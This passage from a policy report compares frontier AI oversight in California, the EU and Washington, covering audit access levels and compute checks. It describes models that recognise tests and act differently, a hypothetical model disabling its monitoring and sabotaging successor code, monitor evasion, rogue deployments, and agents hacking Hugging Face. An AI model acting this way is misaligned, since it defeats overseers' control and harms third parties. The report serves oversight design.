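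Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the law covers. CSIS cites a count by Epoch AI, a research group, of only three models above 10²⁶ operations as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The count relies on estimates and probably misses some models, because many developers do not publish how much compute they use in training. California's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could check who meets them. New York and Illinois will partly solve this problem by publishing lists of registered developers.

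An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. A company that writes its own rule has a large advantage in arguing about what the rule means. A regulator could reduce that advantage by treating ambiguous wording as a binding promise, but this would give companies another reason to promise less.

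*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, predicted before the law took effect that California would have to depend on press reports, employee tips and the attorney general's suspicions because it had no systematic way to verify compliance. The Midas Project's complaint fits that prediction, since it came from outsiders reading published documents. They could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it said it had done, but they could not inspect the model or the company's records.

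Evidence on the quality of the frameworks mostly predates the law. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another scorecard graded companies on the pledges they made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and only Anthropic did fairly well, with a B minus. These grades provide a baseline, and repeating the same exercise in 2027 could show whether a legal duty to publish had changed what companies do.

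Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, reviewed the law a year after its passage and found basic questions still open, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They argue that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They defend the law because requiring companies to reveal what they know should make the next law better informed. But they also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors know the subject well, but several have since gone to work for OpenAI, Anthropic or the California office that receives the reports, so not all of them are independent.

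The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against letting a regulator choose and revise the tests, as Europe has done.

### Europe's duty to evaluate

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models sold in Europe, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reflect the state of the art, so a company that kept using a test after researchers had shown it to be unreliable would have trouble defending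 itself.

This requirement is still narrower than a research mandate. The company has to examine its own models with the best methods available, but it does not have to invent better ones or share what it learns with other developers. If nobody knows how to measure a danger, the law cannot make the company's measurement reliable.

The Act is vague about how to comply, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice with the industry. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

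A company that signs the safety chapter commits to having a framework similar to California's and to sending a report on each model to the AI Office, part of the Commission. The chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation does not appear in the American laws. Signatories must also try to prevent models from deceiving their evaluators. If Heron's maker had signed, it could not easily ignore the difference it had noticed, because the difference casts doubt on the evaluations the code requires. It would at least have to design tests that Heron was less likely to recognise.

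The most disputed requirement is that companies use outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find anyone suitable. According to CSIS, companies objected that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who led the drafting on technical risks, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". The second exception might apply often, since few people can evaluate a frontier model and many of them work for competing companies.

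Europe also requires companies to report much smaller incidents than the American states do. Under the code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a single death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category much better than any of California's. But the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. California's law deals more directly with models used internally.

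The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent of that revenue, or $600 million, which is 600 times California's limit for one violation.

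The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too little time to tell whether the AI Office will use its powers firmly, or whether it has enough skilled staff to evaluate a frontier model and dispute a company's conclusions. As written, the European duty is stronger than any American one, but it is still largely untested.

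### Voluntary testing in Washington

CAISI, the federal testing office, has agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The agreements let government scientists look for dangers that developers have missed, as they did when they found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The agreements do not require developers to do research, and no statute requires a developer to sign one.

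President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a separate review for cyber capabilities. Officials run classified benchmarks to set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross it and become covered frontier models. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would qualify. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

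The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, not before the public launch. Under the order, the government could have had Claude Mythos Preview up to a month before the organisations Anthropic chose to use it for repairing software flaws. That would have helped agencies protect their own systems but delayed everyone else who needed to make repairs.

The review covers only advanced cyber capabilities. Being unusually good at helping to make a biological weapon, or at evading its developer's monitoring, would not qualify a model for review. CAISI can examine other risks under its own agreements, so the two arrangements partly complement each other. The order also told the budget office to look for grant money for AI systems that detect software vulnerabilities. That money could pay for some research, but only on that problem.

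The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed on the voluntary framework the order had called for. The government has kept the framework private, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and smaller developers were unhappy about it.

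### Could voluntary review become approval?

Some officials had wanted the order to require more. CSIS quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as saying in the spring that the White House was studying an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed did not include that requirement.

The government can still pressure a company without a licensing law. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Developers that saw this have good reason to show officials their next models early, even if the order does not require it. The largest developers also want government contracts, and the government helps choose which partners get a covered model first.

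This is evidence of pressure to take part, but it does not show that officials approve each release. A company could give the government its 30 days and then release the model over the government's objections. Outsiders would learn more from a case where a company refused the review, or released a model after officials asked it to wait. If the government did nothing in response, the review would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper.

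Informal approval would let officials stop a dangerous release, as a licence would, but it would lack the protections that normally come with a licence, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Small developers without good contacts in Washington would suffer most, because they would have no published rules to read and could not easily find out what officials wanted.

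### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. They promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also promised to have outsiders assess their controls and an independent board committee review the company's progress. The administration unveiled the accord together with a "super intelligence" executive order (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The vice-president praised the choice to work with companies instead of regulating them, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

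Days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Vice-President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The accord originally had no deadlines. The Force and the six companies agreed on the first ones, which the White House published on 3 December.

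By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

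The accord could lead to some new research, because a company may need to develop better monitoring to keep its promises. But each company sets its own standards and chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not name any question that companies must investigate. Much of the accord also overlaps with what SB 53 requires the signatories it covers to describe in their frameworks. Unlike the accord, SB 53 lets the attorney general sue a company that fails to follow its framework.

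Earlier White House pledges, from 2023, are a reason for caution. When researchers scored the companies that had made them, the average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some may have had protections they did not disclose, but outsiders had no way to tell. The new deadlines are more specific, and anyone can check in January whether a company has named its auditor. The audits will be harder to judge, because the companies' deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before their deadline for setting the standards.

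## How much access does an outside examiner need?

The six companies that signed the September accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire auditors. What those auditors can establish will depend on what the companies let them see. An auditor who can only use a company's public product can check the company's claims about that product, but not its claims about unreleased models or compute use.

### From public documents to a desk in the office

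| What the examiner can see | Claims the examiner can check | Claims that stay out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | The company has a safety framework, and its published results are consistent with it | The company ran the tests as described and published everything important |
| The public product | The product refuses certain dangerous requests | The underlying model lacks the dangerous ability |
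| A version without safeguards | The model failed at a dangerous task even when testers tried hard to make it succeed | The model has no hidden aims |
| Model internals | A known sign of deception is absent from the model's internal activity | The company has no other, more dangerous model |
| Development records and compute logs | The company ran the tests it described, on the model it sells | The records are complete, and staff follow the written procedures |
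| Employee-level access | Staff follow the procedures in practice | Nobody is deliberately hiding anything |

Public documents cover only what a company chooses to publish. *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* estimates the share of safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by having a language model classify the titles of their publications. This method can detect changes in what a company publishes, but it does not measure compute or staff time.

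Suppose an examiner asks the imaginary model Heron for help with a dangerous virus, and Heron refuses. The refusal could come from the model's training or from a separate filter, and somebody might find a way around either. With the filter off and a version of Heron trained not to refuse, the examiner can find out how much help the model could give in the worst case. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model's written reasoning can help an examiner distinguish a refusal or a poor attempt from real inability. Recent models often identify a task as a possible test, which weakens any evidence based on their behaviour.

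Looking inside a model sometimes helps an examiner. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite a contest in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. They also cite a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that did not.

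Their own experiments compared access with an auditor's other needs, data and compute. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, its number of queries and how much of the target model it could access. Extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the internals in measuring whether a simple model treated two groups differently. Access to the internals was decisive when the developer might have swapped in the model's answer to a different question. In detecting lies by four large language models, most of the benefit came from the first internal layer the auditor could access. Access to more layers did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training, but a larger auditor did.

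A company that refuses to show its model's internals could therefore sometimes offer more queries and computing time instead, without weakening the audit. But the first two tasks used about 3,000 very small models, so we can't assume that the same amounts would make up for the missing access on a frontier model.

Even deep access to one model can't show whether the company has another. For that, an examiner needs records, and somebody has to check them against what staff actually do. A METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic tested how easily its monitors could be defeated, which documents would not have settled. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately. METR concluded that current AI models would find the monitors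 very hard to defeat because the company can read the models' reasoning.

The AI Futures Project suggests going beyond employee-level access and auditing compute directly, for example with devices that monitor a data centre's network traffic. A crude version could expose customers' private conversations, though the group thinks technical measures might prevent this.

Examiners also need enough time. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An evaluator with a month can design new tests and repeat any that give a surprising result. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in ability might justify full access to the model's internals.

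Working inside a company does not guarantee broad access. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. They could pursue seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information, as Goyal and colleagues recount. They produced a 91-page report. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The inquiry therefore did not cover why warning signs that staff noticed in late May went unheeded.

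### Four levels of assurance

An audit's readers need to know how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | Could find | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with and without safeguards; some internal documents; a few interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals |
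| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of internals; samples of training logs; compute records; incident records; interviews across the company | Careless safety work; selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; detailed compute accounts; the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
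| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware inspections; surprise visits; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Techniques that nobody has thought of |

A first-level auditor relies heavily on the company's own statements. A second-level auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence, for example by repeating some internal tests and confirming that customers are using the model the auditor examined. In Heron's case, a first-level auditor would test the model and might see nothing wrong. A second-level auditor could also read the internal test results and interview the staff who noticed that Heron behaves differently when tested.

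The fourth level borrows from arms control. It is meant to satisfy a reader who assumes the company will cheat if it can, such as a foreign government that has agreed to limit its own AI development in return.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the second level could be ready by the middle of the year. They were much less sure about the third and fourth, which they thought might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out evaluations or audits, so they have an interest in a market for these services, but Brundage and colleagues are unusually frank about what each level would miss.

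### What a test at release misses

A release test examines one model at one moment, so a correct result can still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The company may have another, riskier model, or may change a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe when it can run programs for hours. A company may also protect its public product but leave the computers that hold its model weights exposed.

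Internal deployment raises several of these problems at once. Heron's maker already uses the model to write research code, months before the planned sale. If Heron put a subtle flaw into the code that trains its successor, a test at release would come too late to prevent it. The test would also probably examine Heron as customers will use it, without the permissions it has inside the company.

The model behind most of the July break-in would never have faced a release test, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An examiner who visited every three months could have found out whether OpenAI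 was monitoring its evaluations, but could have stopped the attack only if present at the time.

The best-known proposal for a new American oversight body has the same gap. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested that companies submit models for review up to 30 days before release. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) want any such body to have guaranteed access to internal models as well. They also want it to certify a company's continuing monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one point in time soon goes out of date.

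METR has tried examining companies instead of individual model releases. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. METR expected deployments that are harder to shut down to become much more plausible within months. It says the deeper access let it state the current limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

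### Examining a company continuously

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from IFP, list five categories of information that companies should share about automated AI research:

- how capable AI systems are in general, and what drives their progress;
- how well they do the tasks involved in AI research, from writing code to choosing experiments;
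- how much of its own research each company has automated, including how often people review the work, how far its internal models are ahead of its public ones, and how it divides its compute;
- how the company manages the risks, and what incidents have occurred;
- the documents that set out how its models should behave.

The third category would probably be the most useful to a continuous examiner, because it can change quickly and only the company has the figures. Suppose that between January and March the share of Heron's code that a human reviews falls from 60 to 10 per cent, while the gap between the company's internal and public models grows from two months to six. An examiner who saw both changes would have good reason to ask who is now checking the code, even though neither change proves that anything is wrong.

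Fist and colleagues do not think the law should require companies to disclose the first three categories. They prefer that companies publish these voluntarily, and want legal duties for risk management, incidents and behaviour documents. Voluntary publication would spare companies a heavy reporting burden, but a company with worrying figures would have the most reason to keep them private. A confidential report to an examiner would be a reasonable compromise for the third category.

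An examiner can check some things less often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing management and security practices once or twice a year, and training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor faster changes, such as a new tool or a weaker filter. An audit's findings would lapse once the system no longer matched the one the auditor had examined.

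People inside the company would still have to interpret what the software found. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, imagines a few outside examiners who read the company's chat channels, look through logs and ask executives for meetings. He argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to train a model, which a company makes long before release. These examiners, whoever employs them, could ask about such a decision while the company could still change it.

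### Checking a claim about compute

Suppose a company says that it spent a quarter of its compute on safety research last quarter. It might say so to satisfy a compute floor, or to reassure investors. An examiner would compare:

- chip purchases, leases, cloud invoices and electricity bills, to establish the total;
- scheduling logs, which record who ran each job, on how many chips and for how long;
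- measurements of how hard the chips worked;
- the plans, code and results for a sample of the jobs labelled as safety research;
- staff assignments and interviews, to confirm who did the work and why;
- the previous quarter's labels, to see whether the company has changed its definition of safety research.

If the company declares 100,000 chips, its declared total over 90 days is 216 million chip-hours. The scheduling logs show 54 million chip-hours of safety research, which is a quarter of that total. But if the invoices show that the company left out 50,000 leased chips, the total rises to 324 million chip-hours and the share falls to 17 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that the uses a company declares should ideally account for all of its compute.

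Even if the total is right, hours can be a misleading measure of computation. A chip may work at less than 1 per cent of its capacity or at around 90 per cent, depending on the job. If safety jobs used 10 per cent of the chips' capacity and all other jobs used 40 per cent, safety research had a quarter of the hours but did less than 8 per cent of the computation. The company did set aside the chips, so its claim is true in hours but badly misleading about how much computation safety research did. A rule would have to specify which measure to use.

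Some mismatches between declared and actual computation are innocent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run that a company declares as 10²⁵ operations but that might actually use 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory.

The labels are harder to check than the totals. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that companies probably already track their compute closely, because it is expensive and they have to plan for it, but that sorting it by use is the main difficulty. An examiner could draw a random sample of the safety jobs and have independent researchers classify them. If a fifth of the 54 million hours labelled as safety turned out to be capability research, safety's share would fall from 25 to 20 per cent.

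Outsiders can do a rougher check from financial accounts. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* calculates from Anthropic's filing that serving paying customers took at most 38 per cent of the company's compute spending in 2025, which left at least 62 per cent for everything else. With that much left over, outsiders could not disprove a company's claim to spend a quarter on safety, but they could if customers accounted for at least 80 per cent, because at most 20 per cent would remain.

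Several false claims could survive even a careful comparison of records:

- The company says it ran a project for safety, when it mainly wanted the capability gains that came with it.
- It says the experiments needed all that compute, when smaller ones would have answered the question.
- It implies that the quarter was typical, when it plans to spend far less in the next one.
- It says the examiner has seen all its compute, when it has another data centre that appears in none of the records it supplied.
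- It says the research made its models safer, when the results were poor or nobody used them.

Looking for the hidden data centre falls to auditors at the third and fourth levels of assurance. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at lower levels to take claims about compute largely on trust. An examiner can reduce the other problems by looking at several quarters and reading the research, but must then judge its quality, on which experts may disagree. An examiner also learns something useful if a company cannot explain where its compute went, because the company may not fully understand what its staff and models are doing.

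### What access costs, and how to protect secrets

Developers resist deep access mainly because an examiner could reveal trade secrets or customers' private data. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary queries can help outsiders work out how a model is built, recover some of its training data or train a competing model. Access to safety filters could expose weaknesses that an attacker might use. An evaluator who works with several companies might also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

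These reasons justify controlling access more than refusing it. An examiner can study a model's internals through a restricted interface without holding a copy of the weights. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read the most sensitive material at the company's offices or on monitored devices. A small "clean team" could see that material under a strict confidentiality agreement and share only its conclusions with the other auditors. Auditors who leaked secrets would face lawsuits and professional penalties. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst about whatever it had withheld, as financial auditors sometimes do.

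An examiner could test a model inside a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, without seeing the model's weights. The company would not see the test questions, so it could not train its next model to pass them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

Evaluators also need good security habits. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and animal codenames for unreleased models. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff learn that a calendar entry on a meeting-room screen can reveal a secret, and that even denying that they have access to a model can help somebody guess who does. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year and takes advice from outside experts. These measures might not stop a determined state,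 but companies cannot yet reliably protect their own weights from one either. An examiner who never holds the weights adds little to the risk that they are stolen. The examiner's findings are a separate risk, because a detailed account of how to misuse a model is dangerous wherever it is stored.

Outside examinations add little to the largest developers' expenses. Anthropic spends about $5 million on compute every two hours, and that sum might pay for a year of the most thorough audits. Staff time is scarcer, since the engineers who can best answer an examiner's questions are often building the next model. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms, so that companies need not negotiate each evaluation separately, and a dedicated employee to coordinate the work. Delay is mostly a problem for tests tied to a release. An examiner who already knows the company could do much of the work earlier,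 though this would mean more frequent interruptions.

Confidentiality also limits what the public learns. In METR's pilot, the companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could redact or anonymise their own information. METR also admits that, partly to preserve good relations, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that had little bearing on its conclusions. A better agreement would let a company redact how its models work, but not conceal that it withdrew, refused a request or failed a check.

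## Who should examine the companies, and who should be able to stop them?

An examiner with access can find a problem, but someone then has to decide whether it is serious and what the company must do about it. The examiner may not be the right person to make either decision. Most of the American bills and company proposals of 2026 call for outsiders to examine frontier models, but they differ on who should act on the findings.

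### Four separate jobs

Overseeing a model involves setting a standard, testing the model against it, judging the result and ordering a remedy. A law can divide these tasks among several bodies, though people who argue about "auditing" often treat them as one job.

Suppose a standard forbids a model from disabling its own monitoring software in more than 10 per cent of test runs. Testers put Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, into a simulated office network 50 times. In 30 runs, its written reasoning shows that it has recognised a test, and it never disables the monitoring. In the other 20, it disables the monitoring three times. Heron passes if the testers count all 50 runs (6 per cent), but fails if they count only the 20 in which it did not seem to suspect a test (15 per cent). With only 20 such runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent. Even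 if the testers do nothing wrong, whether Heron passes depends on who interprets the results.

Officials also have to choose a remedy. They could bar Heron from changing the code that trains its successor, allow sales only to trusted customers, delay the sale or shut the model down. An official who can only shut a model down or leave it alone will probably leave it alone in most doubtful cases.

| Proposal | Sets the standard | Tests | Judges | Orders a remedy |
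|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Government | Independent verification organisations | Commerce regulator | The same regulator, by refusing approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Company, within a general legal aim | Independent verification organisations | Verifier, then Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
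| OpenAI's blueprint | Company, using government test methods | CAISI; certified private assessors | Company | Nobody before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Company | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court | Federal court, if Commerce asks |

The first column probably matters most. If the company wrote the standard, even an on-site examiner with full access to the model can only report that the company broke its own promises. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate to let the government set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory independent evaluation both before a company uses a model internally and before it sells the model.

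### How the federal proposals changed in six months

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a federal override of state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos were a reason to support the bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

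The draft relied on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license to check developers. They would monitor the most powerful models continuously and report to CAISI, the federal testing office, at least twice a year. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, says that if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft also shielded verifiers from liability. Without a shield, a single missed catastrophe could bankrupt a verifier, so the protection would make verifiers easier to recruit, but it would also remove a reason for them to be careful.

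On 23 July the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and divide them into three tiers. Large developers would need an outside auditor to certify that they followed their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks were good enough. The Illinois law has no equivalent of this second check.

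The July bill gave the Commerce secretary power to suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, BillTrack50 reports. It also required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and told the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to check whether auditors were independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Like the June draft, it would have overridden state laws such as California's SB 53.

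By early December Trahan had revised the bill, and there were also two stronger proposals. None of the three would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor, was still talking to Trahan but had not formally signed on to the new version.

### The three bills of December 2026

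Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act at the start of December. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Because Maloy is a Republican, this is the only one of the three proposals with formal support from both parties.

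The draft is also the first federal bill to address automated AI research directly. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Limits on inputs would be easier to check than limits on capability but would go out of date sooner, as with the compute thresholds in existing laws.

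Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent verification organisations doing the testing. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) for "truly independent monitors" inside the companies and a law covering all of them. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies might benefit from the bill, because a formal system can include safeguards that informal pressure lacks.

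The revised FRONTIER Act leaves the most to private judgement. It too uses verification organisations and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, says the July version did set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. Both descriptions can be true, because the law would state an aim and leave companies and their verifiers to work out what it meant for a particular model.

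The penalties differ too. The SAFE AI Act would impose civil penalties for violations, according to its sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a much simpler claim against OpenAI under such a rule. The July FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Even $90 million is only about what Anthropic spends on compute in a day and a half. A refusal under the MONITOR Act could cost a developer far more, because the developer could not sell the model at all.

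All three bills centre on testing, and a company could pass a test without doing much research. The SAFE AI Act might indirectly produce more research than the other two. A company can't keep meaningful human oversight of automated research unless somebody has worked out how people can oversee it, so a demanding standard would oblige companies to find out. Liability to third parties would also give companies and their insurers a reason to pay for research that prevents accidents.

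Timing is the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, routine testing would begin around September 2028. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, cyber capabilities would double almost four times in those 18 months. A shorter delay would be better only if the government could recruit evaluators in time. One compromise would be to start with the two or three largest developers.

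None of the bills is close to becoming law. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will then have to introduce or reintroduce their bills. The president would still have to sign whatever passed.

### Heron under each bill

Suppose each law is fully in effect. Heron's maker begins training the model in January, wants to start using it to write research code in March, and plans to sell it in June. The simulated-network test described above produces its ambiguous result.

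The SAFE AI Act would let the government act before training ended, for example by limiting how much compute the company added to each new model. Government evaluators would test Heron before March, so they could see the three failures before Heron wrote any research code. They could run the test several hundred more times, or design one that Heron was less likely to recognise. The government might then let Heron write code only if a person approved every change to the training process. In June, the Commerce secretary could block the sale if Heron still failed the standard. If the secretary allowed the sale and Heron later broke into another company's systems, its maker would have to pay for the damage.

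The MONITOR Act requires approval at release, so Heron could write research code from March to June without it, although verifiers might learn about this when they tested the model. In June the company would need the regulator's approval. If the regulator could not decide between 6 and 15 per cent, it could withhold approval until somebody ran more tests, and the company would bear the cost of waiting.

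Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would ask whether the company's framework dealt adequately with models that disable their monitoring. If the framework did not cover the problem, the verifier could call it inadequate. If the framework used the 10 per cent limit and counted all the runs, the company could argue that Heron had passed, and there would be no federal standard to settle the argument. The government could still block the sale or, under the July version, restrict Heron's internal use. But that version required an imminent catastrophic risk, and three failures in a simulated office would probably not qualify, so Heron would go on sale unless the company decided not to sell it.

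The outcome in a doubtful case depends heavily on what happens if no official decides. The MONITOR Act keeps a model off the market until an official approves it, while the FRONTIER Act allows its sale until an official intervenes. An overworked regulator would therefore keep some safe models off the market under the MONITOR Act and allow the sale of some unsafe ones under the FRONTIER Act.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

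*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, proposes requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and publish the findings with its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

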